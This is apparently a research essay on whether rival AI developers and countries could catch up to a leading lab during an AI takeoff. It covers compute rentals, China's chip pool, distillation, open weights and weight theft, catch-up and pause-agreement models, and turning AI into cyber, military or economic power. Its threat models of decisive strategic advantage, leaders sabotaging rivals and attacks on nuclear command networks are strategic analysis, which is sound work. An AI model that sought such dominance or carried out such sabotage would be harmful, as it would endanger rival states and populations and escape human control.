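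This deal is a problem for balance-of-power optimists, because it moved chips away from a follower. SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five labs, and its parent company rented a large share of it to a lab that already had nearly twice as much. Evans (2026) thinks SpaceX did this because it had "screwed up its models". A lab whose models sell well can usually outbid one whose models don't, so a rental market will tend to concentrate compute with the leader.

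However, either side could end the May agreements with 90 days' notice. An owner with such a contract could take its chips back in three months, and if it were renting them to the leader, the leader would lose them. Cloud companies that also develop AI may therefore be among the fastest followers. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs". These companies may also learn enough about Anthropic's use of compute to adjust their own strategies. Some of Anthropic's other contracts run for up to 20 years and may protect it better.

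Renting would be harder in an emergency, when many developers would want chips at once. Anthropic alone had contracts for $417 billion of compute starting in 2026 and 2027, and at least $125 billion more starting between 2028 and 2031. According to Evans, Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta would rent out excess capacity if it had overspent. But few owners would have any during a takeoff. A follower with spare room and power in an existing data center could instead buy chips and have them working a few months after the sale.

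### What a government could take over

A government can order companies to pool their chips, and China's pool would be large. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the country has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about an eighth of the world's total, and more than any one American lab had at the end of 2025.

But China might not have access to all of it in a crisis. About a million of the 2.8 million are in data centers abroad, especially in Southeast Asia, where the United States could press the owners to cut off Chinese users. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use these chips for large training runs anyway, because of network delays. A reader replied that restrictions on sending Chinese users' data abroad are the more likely obstacle. The reader seems right, since a training run can take place entirely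 inside one foreign data center.

Of the 1.8 million in China itself, about half are Chinese-made. The rest are foreign chips, about half of them smuggled, and Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips. If the Chinese government put all 1.8 million into a single research program, that program would have about 70% of OpenAI's research compute, assuming OpenAI's compute tripled in 2026 and half of it went to research. OpenAI planned to roughly triple its spending on compute that year. Under the square-root formula, the Chinese program would progress at 0.83 of OpenAI's speed.

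On paper, China is therefore a much stronger follower than its rate of chip production suggests, but the program would have to combine chips that come from about a dozen makers, run different software and are now used by dozens of companies for their own purposes. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, report that many Chinese teams keep their scarce Nvidia chips for training and use Huawei chips for serving, partly because Huawei's software crashes often and is poorly documented. The serving chips that a Chinese program could redirect would thus often be the ones least suited to research. Getting the chips to work together would probably take months, even though the government could issue the order in a day.

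### Ways to copy a leader

Rivals can copy some products quickly without inside knowledge, because they can see most of what a product does by using it. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. According to Sacra's timeline, OpenAI released a similar command-line tool in April and a cloud version in May.

Training methods are harder to copy when the leader keeps the details secret, but a follower still benefits from knowing that something is possible. OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its own, R1, in January 2025. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of Anthropic's later acceleration, Anthropic took about a year to get the same benefit. So a published or widely understood method may take from a few months to a year to spread, even among strong labs.

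Researchers who change employers can pass on things that nobody publishes, such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and five years later it was among the leading AI developers. Those founders had to build a company first, but researchers who join an established lab could plausibly help it within weeks. They can contribute only what they personally know, however, and they can't bring the leader's chips.

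Knowing the leader's methods should save a follower many failed experiments, but even a lab that is catching up needs several times the compute of its final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Z.ai, use most of their research compute before the final run, as OpenAI does.

In distillation, a follower sends the leader's model many questions or tasks, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This could take only weeks if the follower already has a capable base model. The follower can copy only the behavior that the leader gives it access to, and the leader can limit that access by closing suspicious accounts, hiding the steps of the model's reasoning, or keeping its best model for internal use.

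A follower can advance fastest by using a model with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone with enough chips can download and run the model within hours or days. The American company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. American hosting companies also offer Moonshot's larger Kimi K3, released in July 2026. But open weights can only bring a follower level with the best published model, and the leading American labs don't publish theirs. A follower that stole the leader's weights could run the leader's own model.

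### How far behind the best open models are

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The gap averaged 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports a shorter lag of about 2 to 3.5 months. It matches each record-setting open model to the earliest proprietary model with the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Chinese labs made most of the open models that recently narrowed the gap, so these figures are also a reasonable guide to how far China is behind.

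The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared the two on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private benchmarks are probably more reliable because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so lags measured on public tests may make followers look closer than they are.

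A single trend line also oversimplifies how the lag has changed. *How far behind is open-source AI?* dates the widest gap, 9.8 months, to DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, while *How far behind are open models?* dates the smallest gap to around R1, which came out a month later. Both could be right, because R1 was a reasoning model and V3 was not, and a single release can change the lag by months. But the estimates disagree even about V3. SemiAnalysis found that it matched GPT-4o, then about seven months old, rather than the older Claude 3 Opus. Any of these lags could be off by more than a month or two.

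More importantly, all of these estimates compare only released models. Anthropic had Mythos Preview at least two months before the public could use a model of the same class. If a leader typically has a two-month head start, Epoch's estimated gap grows from four months to six, and the gap on private benchmarks grows from 8–10 months to 10–12. Followers have unreleased models too, and if they hold them back equally long, no correction is needed. But a lab that competes by publishing its weights probably has less reason to wait.

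Users' feedback may give closed labs a further advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes reinforcement learning directly from this feedback as the first clear technical area where closed labs could dominate. A follower that downloads a model doesn't get the ongoing corrections from the leader's customers. Interconnects also argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open ones in "perpetual catch-up". Measuring the lag on old tasks would miss some of this difference.

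### Time to train a model

A follower that neither downloads nor steals a finished model has to train one. The time this takes is roughly

training time = computation needed / (number of chips × useful work per chip)

Suppose the leader trains a model in three months. A follower with half as many chips of the same quality needs six months for the same run. With 7% of the chips, it needs 43 months. Cottier and Bye estimated that share for Huawei's Horinger campus compared with Colossus 2.

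Waiting for better algorithms would reduce the computation a follower needs. If efficiency doubles every six months, as Eth and Davidson estimated, a follower that begins a year after the leader and knows the latest methods needs only a quarter as much. Its run would take about 11 months. It could also train a smaller model, or adapt an open one, which takes far less computation and probably only weeks. A follower with few chips therefore has a strong reason to copy weights, even if this means starting with a weaker model.

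### Time to deploy and the number of copies

A follower with a perfect copy of the leader's model would still be short of chips to run it. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. At one byte each, they fill 2,800 gigabytes. An H100 chip commonly has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the follower would need at least 35 H100s to load the model once, plus more memory for the tasks in progress. Each set of chips can work on many tasks at once, but only up to a limit, so running more copies takes more sets.

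With the same model, software and type of chip, a follower with 7% of the leader's chips can run about 7% as many working copies. If the leader can run a million, the follower can run about 70,000. Each copy is as capable as one of the leader's, but the leader can test about fourteen times as many ideas, or serve fourteen times as many offices, factories or military units.

The number of copies is much harder to estimate than this ratio. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models. A follower can therefore compensate for lower quality by running more copies of a smaller model. This works for routine tasks that the smaller model can do, but not for research that needs the leader's best model.

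The 7% figure also changes if the follower's chips or software differ from the leader's. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore run nearly 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. A follower with last year's hardware and serving software might run about 4% as many copies as the leader, rather than 7%.

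China may be better able to deploy a copied model than to train a new one because of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The H20 has weak arithmetic performance but a lot of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for serving models. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. If each could serve as many users as an H100, China's capacity to run models would be about 4.1 million H100-equivalents instead of 2.8 million.

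The number of copies matters even more once AI does the research. The square-root formula assumes that both labs have equally good human staff, so a follower with 7% of the leader's research compute still progresses at 26% of the leader's speed. When AI models replace the staff, the follower has only 7% as many researchers and 7% of the compute for experiments. If labor and compute count equally, as Davidson and Houlden assume, its total research input is 7% of the leader's. Duplicated work would reduce the leader's advantage, so with the exponent *l* at 0.6, the follower would progress at about 20% of the leader's speed if both had the same software.

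## How a lead measured in months grows or shrinks as progress speeds up

A follower that moves at a fifth of the leader's speed falls further behind every month. But the gap in capabilities can also widen when the follower reaches every stage exactly six months after the leader, because the leader may make far more progress in six months than it used to.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, gave a simple rule for this in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes a larger and larger ratio. For two developers on the same path,

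leader's level / follower's level = 2^(calendar lag / doubling time)

When AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, a six-month lead keeps the leader's software twice as efficient as the follower's. At Davidson and Houlden's median speed-up of eight times, software would double in efficiency about every three weeks. A six-month lead would then span eight doublings, making the leader's software 256 times as efficient. The follower would have to cut its lag to about three weeks to keep the ratio at two.

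Buterin's worst case is a sudden jump, such as an algorithm equivalent to a hundredfold increase in compute. Whoever found it first would use it to find all the other improvements first. He doubted that competitors would then stay "within sight of each other". But his rule doesn't account for copying, and followers in AI have so far copied a great deal.

### Kokotajlo's case for a short lead

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive even in a gradual takeoff. He applied chess's Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time, to armed forces. He estimated that the Germany of 1939 would have had roughly a 400-point advantage over the entire world of 1910. He noted that ironclad steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He concluded that a great power with a 30-year lead could have conquered everyone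 else at several points since the Industrial Revolution. If progress ran 10 times as fast, a 3-year lead would give the same advantage, and if it ran 100 times as fast, a 0.3-year lead would.

This conversion assumes that factories and armies speed up along with research, which may not happen. It also doesn't explain how anyone would get so far ahead, which no great power managed to do. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and skills. Kokotajlo thought an AI project could keep its secrets better than a whole economy could.

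In Kokotajlo's model, each project discovers ideas and decides whether to publish or hoard them. It can use its own hoard and everything public, and the more ideas it can use, the faster it discovers new ones. The project with the largest hoard keeps pulling further ahead of its nearest rival, even though the rest of the world combined discovers more ideas than it does. Kokotajlo expected leaks and successful spying to increase only a little, because the people and institutions would be much the same as today. He also didn't expect investors to press much harder for revenue, which would force a lab to sell products that others could study.

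He imagined that the leading labs would "go quiet" and that a one-year lead would narrow to six months midway through the takeoff. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. By his own multiplier, the figure should be 5 to 50 years, so the lead would reach the 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as during the Industrial Revolution.

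### The flaw in the argument

A few months later Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had measured the lead in hoarded ideas and then treated it as a lead in time. He compared the projects to two identical cars that enter a highway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. So even if every project hoards everything, the leader's lead in time stays the same.

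If projects share ideas, a lead measured in months shrinks as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo considered a leader that gets 90% of its new ideas from public research. If the leader has 36 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains one a month, the lag is 36 months. If public research then speeds up until the follower gains ten ideas a month, and the leader's advantage has meanwhile grown to 45 ideas, the lag falls to four and a half months. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years during the 20th century.

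The correction is sound, but it doesn't show that the leader gets weaker. One reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe." The reader has a good point, because in a conflict the leader can use any technology its opponent doesn't yet have. The capability gap determines how much the leader can do, and catch-up time determines how long it can keep doing it. In the example above, the leader's hoard grew by a quarter while the lag fell by seven eighths.

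The outcome also depends on whether leaks speed up along with research. Another reader suggested that they might not, because leaking and spying are social processes. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but could not tell whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lag. He still thought that 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive advantage.

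His revision therefore helps the case of balance-of-power optimists most if many firms and universities take part in the takeoff. If the leading lab finds nearly all its new ideas with its own AI, there is hardly any outside progress to help the follower catch up.

### A model of a follower that copies

Gan combines accelerating research and copying in one model. Capability, *F*, is 0 when AI can automate machine learning engineering and 1 when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's progress follows

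leader's speed = φ(*F*) × √(*x* × *K*)

Here *K* is the leader's compute, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the share of it that goes to capabilities research. Because of the square root, research capacity doubles only every 12 months. φ(*F*) is the productivity of research with AI of capability *F*, and it rises tenfold as *F* goes from 0 to 1. By the end of the 18-month takeoff, the leader moves 28 times as fast as at the start, with a factor of 10 from better AI and 2.8 from more compute.

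The follower does research of its own and also copies:

follower's speed = own research + *d* × *G*

The follower's own research follows the same law as the leader's, at a lower level. Each month, diffusion closes a share *d* (10.6% in the baseline) of the capability gap *G*. Diffusion therefore slows as the follower approaches the leader, and stops if the follower catches up.

In this model, the capability gap, the calendar lag and the catch-up time don't always move together. The gap can widen during a takeoff while the lag shortens, and it can stay fixed during a pause while the catch-up time falls.

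### Why six months of lag can take twelve to close

Suppose the leader halts, and take the follower's own research speed as a constant, *a*. Each month, own research closes a fixed amount of the gap, and diffusion closes a fixed share of what is left. If the gap was *G*₀ when the leader halted, then after *t* months it is

*G* = (*G*₀ + *a*/*d*) × e^(−*d* × *t*) − *a*/*d*

Setting *G* to zero and solving for *t* gives the catch-up time, *C*:

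*C* = ln(1 + *u*) / *d*, where *u* = *d* × *G*₀ / *a*

The number *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, its speed was *a* + *d* × *G*₀, so its calendar lag was *G*₀ divided by that speed. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

*C* / lag = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

As diffusion becomes negligible, this ratio approaches 1, and a follower six months behind needs six months to catch up. The ratio is 2 when *u* is about 3.9, meaning that diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress at the moment the leader halts. A follower six months behind then closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and needs another six to close the remaining 31%. By the time it catches up, it is moving at a fifth of its original speed.

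However, the 12-month catch-up time is an assumption, and the large role of diffusion follows from it. Gan took both the lag and the catch-up time from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). That proposal put the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. With the same catch-up time, diffusion would supply 94% of the follower's progress if the lag were 4 months and 58% if it were 8. Gan's full model, in which research keeps accelerating, gives 81% for a 6-month lag.

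The same assumption makes the follower's own research slow. If the follower had the same capability as the leader on the same date, its research would run at 13% of the leader's speed, which is what 1.7% of the leader's compute would provide. China could probably do better, since it might have about 70% of OpenAI's research compute if it pooled all the chips in the country.

Gan also considers stronger followers that start with the same six-month lag. The compute shares below come from squaring each follower's research speed relative to the leader's.

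| Follower's compute, as a share of the leader's | Initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time | Catch-up time after a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (baseline) | 81% | 12.0 months | 5.7 months |
| About 7% | 61% | 9.1 months | 3.6 months |
| About 18% | 41% | 7.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 50% | None | 6.0 months | 1.7 months |
| 100% | None | 4.4 months | 1.2 months |

A follower with half the leader's compute has what the leader had six months earlier, so it simply repeats the leader's last six months. With no diffusion, the catch-up time in months is

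*C* = 12 × log₂(1 + (1 − 2^(−lag/12)) / *k*)

where *k* is the follower's research capacity divided by the leader's. For a lag of six months, the part in the inner brackets is 0.293. With equal compute, *k* is 1, and *C* is 12 × log₂(1.293), or 4.4 months.

If the leader halted, another well-equipped American lab would therefore catch up much sooner than a country that relies on copying. Even if two followers had the same lag on a capability index, one could take almost three times as long as the other to catch up.

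### The same lag at the start and end of a takeoff

Catching a leader that keeps going is much harder. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, the leader's capability after *m* months is

*F* = −log₁₀(1 − (2^(*m*/12) − 1) / 2.03)

This gives −0.06 six months before the takeoff begins, so a six-month lag is a gap of about 0.06 at the start. If the follower repeats the leader's path six months later, the gap grows to 0.20 at month 12 and 0.32 at month 15. When the leader reaches 1 at month 18, the follower is at 0.29, where the leader was at month 12, and the gap is about 0.7.

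With the same compute, the leader's AI starts out about 14% more productive at research than the follower's and ends up five times as productive. To finish with a gap of only 0.06, the follower would have to be five or six days behind.

Diffusion at Gan's baseline rate makes surprisingly little difference. Under his equations, the follower is at about 0.36 when the leader finishes. By then, the follower's lag has fallen from six months to just under five, but the gap has grown elevenfold, to about 0.64. Someone tracking only the calendar lag would conclude that the follower was catching up.

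A longer takeoff also makes little difference. If the leader took 36 months, a six-month lag would still be worth about 0.6 at the end, because most of the acceleration comes late. The result depends more on Gan's assumption that better AI makes research ten times as productive. A single scale also hides differences between fields. A reader of Kokotajlo's review distinguished a broad lead across many capabilities from a "tall" lead in a single important one. A follower might be far behind in AI research but level in shipbuilding or missiles.

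### Why a pause does not stop the clock

Gan built the model to study an agreement in which both countries stop improving their AI. The capability gap stays fixed during the pause, but each side keeps adding chips. A follower that secretly restarted its program would therefore catch up faster the longer it had waited. In the baseline, it would need 12 months to catch up if it restarted immediately, 8.61 months if it waited one year, and 5.74 months if it waited two.

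To find out when this would undermine the agreement, Gan assigns values to the outcomes. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out without an answer from its rival gets 3.2. Inspectors discover a secret program at an average rate of *n* findings a month, and if they do so within a response window of *w* months, the other side restarts and the cheater gets only the 1.0 of a race. Cheating does not pay as long as

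*n* ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) / *w* = 0.383 / *w*

The inspections must also leave each country better off than racing would. Keeping the pause instead of racing raises each country's payoff by 1.5, and each unit of *n* lowers it by 27, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. For a secret advance by the follower, the window is the catch-up time, which falls below that level at month 18.9. Self-interest can support cooperation until then, but afterward the necessary inspections would lower each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

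All of these inputs are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values a country places on survival and control. The date is very sensitive to them. Halving the cost of inspections extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the limit would be month 10.9. If the two countries had equal compute and the follower was still six months behind, they could not begin an agreement at the baseline inspection cost but could at half that cost. The direction of the result is more reliable than the date, because more chips make a breakout faster in every version of the model.

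A weaker point of the model is that it counts passing the frozen leader as a decisive gain for a cheater. In Gan's baseline, a follower that cheated throughout a 36-month pause would pass the leader but still lose the race to the top of the scale, because once ahead it would have nobody to copy. The leader would reach the top first, at month 39.6. The agreement would therefore be more durable if a brief lead were worth little.

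A leader may also stop without a treaty. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that both lose their profits if AI development causes a disaster. If the risk is high enough, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then waits while the follower races to catch up. If the risk is low, both race without stopping. At intermediate risk, either pattern can be an equilibrium.

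Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. A firm that hides its internal models until release, as labs already do with some models, can build a larger lead before its rival responds. If the baseline follower in Gan's model restarted one month late after a discovery, the limit of the agreement would move from month 18.9 to month 14.8.

### Whether copying speeds up along with research

In Gan's model, the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month, however fast research becomes. Recent data support the idea that developers further behind gain more. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compared how far 12 developers were from their best rival with how much they improved in later releases. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement, and the relationship remained after the analysis controlled for overall model strength.

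That result could arise without copying, because developers may work hardest on their weakest categories, and a model that scores low by chance will usually have a better-scoring successor. But copying seems to have accelerated so far, since SemiAnalysis found that the time open models took to catch up halved with each new generation. People still directed the research in these cases, so the data are weak evidence about a takeoff in which AI directs it.

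Kokotajlo expects the leader's advances to nearly stop spreading to rivals during a takeoff. If the leader's research ran 100 times as fast as today, human engineers who reverse-engineered its products would still work at human speed, and anything they learned would be obsolete by the time they could use it. Leaks would become rarer because few or no people would know the important secrets. A human spy could not join a workforce of AIs in a data center, and a lab could more easily stop its AIs from leaking than an industry can silence all its employees. The leader's better AI would also help it defend against hackers.

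Tom Davidson agrees that spying and hacking would decline, but thinks they account for only a small part of diffusion. Followers learn more from what a leader publishes and sells. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, it included a graph of how performance rose with the computing used for each answer, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Followers would also have their own AI, and he sees no reason why AI should speed up invention more than imitation, since an imitator starts with more clues.

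Much of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Davidson was about how good the follower's AI would be. Kokotajlo had in mind a leader with superhuman AI and followers without it. In *AI 2027*, when the leader's algorithms improve at 100 times the human pace, a project six months behind still has AI that is worse than the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that six months of such a takeoff could increase effective compute a millionfold. He compared this to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast, and accepted that followers might then be unable to copy the leader quickly enough.

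Gan's equations can show how much this dispute matters. In the table, the takeoff lasts 18 months and every follower starts six months behind.

| Follower | Capability gap at the end | Calendar lag at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, but diffusion stops when the takeoff begins | 1.01 | 19 months |
| Baseline, with diffusion steady at 10.6% a month | 0.64 | 4.9 months |
| Baseline, but diffusion speeds up as much as the leader's research | 0.10 | About 10 days |
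| Half the leader's compute, no diffusion | 0.71 | 6 months |
| As much compute as the leader, no diffusion | 0.39 | 1.9 months |

The baseline follower's outcome depends almost entirely on diffusion. If diffusion stops, the follower still has not automated machine learning engineering when the leader surpasses human scientists in every field. If diffusion speeds up in step with research, the follower finishes about ten days behind. A follower with as much compute as the leader can cut its lag to less than two months without copying anything, but its capability gap still grows more than sixfold.

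Kokotajlo's argument is stronger for methods that a lab uses only internally, and Davidson's for anything it sells. In Whitfill's example of how sales could help a rival, OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7 and GPT-7 to build GPT-8, and a fast follower could then use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 without having paid for the earlier steps. OpenAI could prevent this by keeping its best models to itself, and a leader with Anthropic's cash reserves could afford to do so for about as long as Gan's whole takeoff. Two closely matched labs would find it harder to refuse customers, since each would expect the other to serve them. Diffusion is therefore likely to be weakest when one leader is already well ahead and followers need it most.

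A rival might still close most of the gap by stealing the leader's weights once during a takeoff. AI Futures Project, to which Kokotajlo belongs, warns that American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, so China might get superhuman AI right after those companies do. It suggests that slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead than racing would.

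Davidson also argues that the leader's software will eventually approach its ceiling. In Burtsev's model, too, even a strong feedback loop stops sustaining itself once a line of research nears its limits. The leader would then slow down, and followers could catch up, as they would if the leader had stopped.

In Gan's full-speed race, the baseline follower would still need about 10 months to catch up after the leader ran out of improvements, down from 12. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need about 1.7 months. Kokotajlo accepts that followers could catch up, or nearly so, if the leader left them alone for long enough, but he doesn't expect it to. A leader that knew its advantage would end in six months would have a strong reason to slow its rivals before then, through sabotage or by persuading its government to merge their compute into a project it controlled. Followers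 that arrive two to ten months late may still be able to restore a balance, depending on how much the leader can do before they do.

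## How long it takes to turn better AI into power

What a leader can do before followers catch up depends on how fast it can put its AI to use. A model gives its owner power over others only when the owner uses it to break into networks, equip an army or run an economy, and all of these take time even with the best AI. This conversion time is *P* in the timing condition, *M* < *T* + *P* − *U*, and each extra month of it gives followers another month to mobilize.

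*P* is the conversion time that remains when the takeoff ends, so a leader can shorten it by starting earlier. If equipping an army takes 24 months and the leader begins 15 months before the end of the takeoff, *P* is 9 months. But starting early slows research, because a chip that runs agents for the army can't run experiments. Under Gan's square-root rule, a leader that moved half of its research compute to military work would do research at 71% of its former speed, which would lengthen *T*.

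### Cyber operations

Cyber operations are the fastest route because they need little hardware beyond the chips that run the model. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known software flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend, so Anthropic led its nearest rival by roughly four months.

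It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, so the increase may have come from their searching harder. In curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

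A leader would also need to chain many steps together inside a real network. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to Epoch AI, the model completed one of the institute's simulated networks in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. However, the journalist Tom Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) adds that early users still needed people to direct the models and check their results. So the leader needs skilled staff as well as a model, but a government or large lab already employs such people. *P* for cyber operations is probably days or weeks.

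Defenders usually take longer, because they have to install fixes on every exposed machine. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, the AI researcher Kaj Sotala quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier's view that attackers generally benefit from new security technology first, because bureaucracy and law don't hold them back. Anthropic reversed this order by giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, but a leader that meant to attack would not give defenders that head start.

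A fast attack is not necessarily decisive, though. Schneier also observed that society mostly wins, because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy it. *Against racing to AGI* notes that even states with leading cyber forces have carried out few very damaging attacks, including during wars. A leader would probably gain more by using cyber operations to disrupt followers' training runs, which would lengthen *M*. Followers can also use cyber operations to steal the leader's model. Observers generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can stop the best-resourced state attackers. A quick effort of a few months is unlikely to raise them to level four or five.

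### Military advantage

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A country with level-30 AI might be able to dominate rivals at level 15, but not at level 29. During a takeoff, a lag of a few months could grow into the larger of these gaps. But the leader must still turn its better AI into better armed forces.

The political scientists Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies, thought it rather unlikely that AI would quickly bring military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and progress in robotics has been too slow for AI to produce them quickly. If AI only designs better weapons, its owner still has to wait for factories to build them. But a leader can update the software in drones it already owns within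 days, so a country with a large arsenal could turn better AI into military power much faster than one that has to build its arsenal first.

Even a much stronger army may not be able to dominate a country with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. To prevent retaliation, an attacker could try to destroy all the other side's weapons at once, cut the communications used to launch them, or build missile defenses good enough to stop them.

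Destroying every weapon is very hard because some are on submarines. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is vast and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help find them by combining data from thousands of sensors and fleets of underwater drones, but someone would first have to build and deploy those drones. Missile launchers on trucks are easier targets because AI is good at finding patterns in the satellite images and intercepted signals that states already collect.

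To prevent retaliation, an attacker must destroy every target. Suppose ten submarines and launchers are hidden, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. At 99% each, it is about 90%, which still leaves one chance in ten of retaliation. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

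The attacker also can't test its plan on the real target, however good its AI is. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that gave the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with 100% certainty, and then whether the president would risk the country on it. A follower can add to this doubt cheaply, even without comparable AI, by covering roads with netting, building decoys or playing recordings of submarines underwater.

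The communications behind nuclear weapons may be more vulnerable. A bunker 700 meters underground is safe from AI-aimed missiles, but hackers might still disable the networks that connect it to the weapons. Nobody can rehearse that attack on the real network either. If AI did make a leader confident that the attack would work, the leader could turn better AI into power almost as fast as in other cyber operations, and followers would have little time to install backup systems.

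Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. A takeoff could open windows of vulnerability, and the most dangerous may be those that rivals can't see. Rivals may not know if the leader gets much better at analyzing intelligence it already collects, but they can see it fill the ocean with sensors or build a large missile shield, and respond. In *M* < *T* + *P* − *U*, gaining military advantage through software therefore means a short *P* and a long *U*, while gaining it through industry means a long *P* and a short *U*.

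A nuclear follower may act before the leader's plan is ready. According to *Against racing to AGI*, the mere impression that a rival can find a state's weapons could undermine deterrence and push states toward launching at ambiguous signs of attack. The paper also examines a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the data centers involved or, as a last resort, bomb them. A follower could make this threat with its existing weapons, without mobilizing. But the threat works only if both sides believe it, and better algorithms and chips would let developers use smaller data centers, which are harder to find.

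Even when nuclear deterrence works, it protects only the interests a country cares about enough to risk nuclear war. Winter-Levy notes that Russia can resist American pressure on such matters even though the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. They include Russia's territory and the survival of its government, but probably not its share of world trade. Deterrence doesn't help countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally to protect them, and it doesn't help a firm that is losing all its customers to a rival.

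### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could also gain dominance through economic growth. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines this possibility, and he presents it as a speculative first attempt. If one country eventually produced more than 99% of world output, it would have a decisive strategic advantage without having attacked anyone, threatened their territory, or broken an international norm.

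Davidson's argument applies Buterin's rule about faster-than-exponential growth to whole economies. In recent history, countries have grown exponentially, doubling their output roughly every 30 years. Davidson argues that this would end once AI and robots could do all mental and physical work. A country could then invest its output in more labor, which would produce more output to invest. He illustrates the result with

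*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

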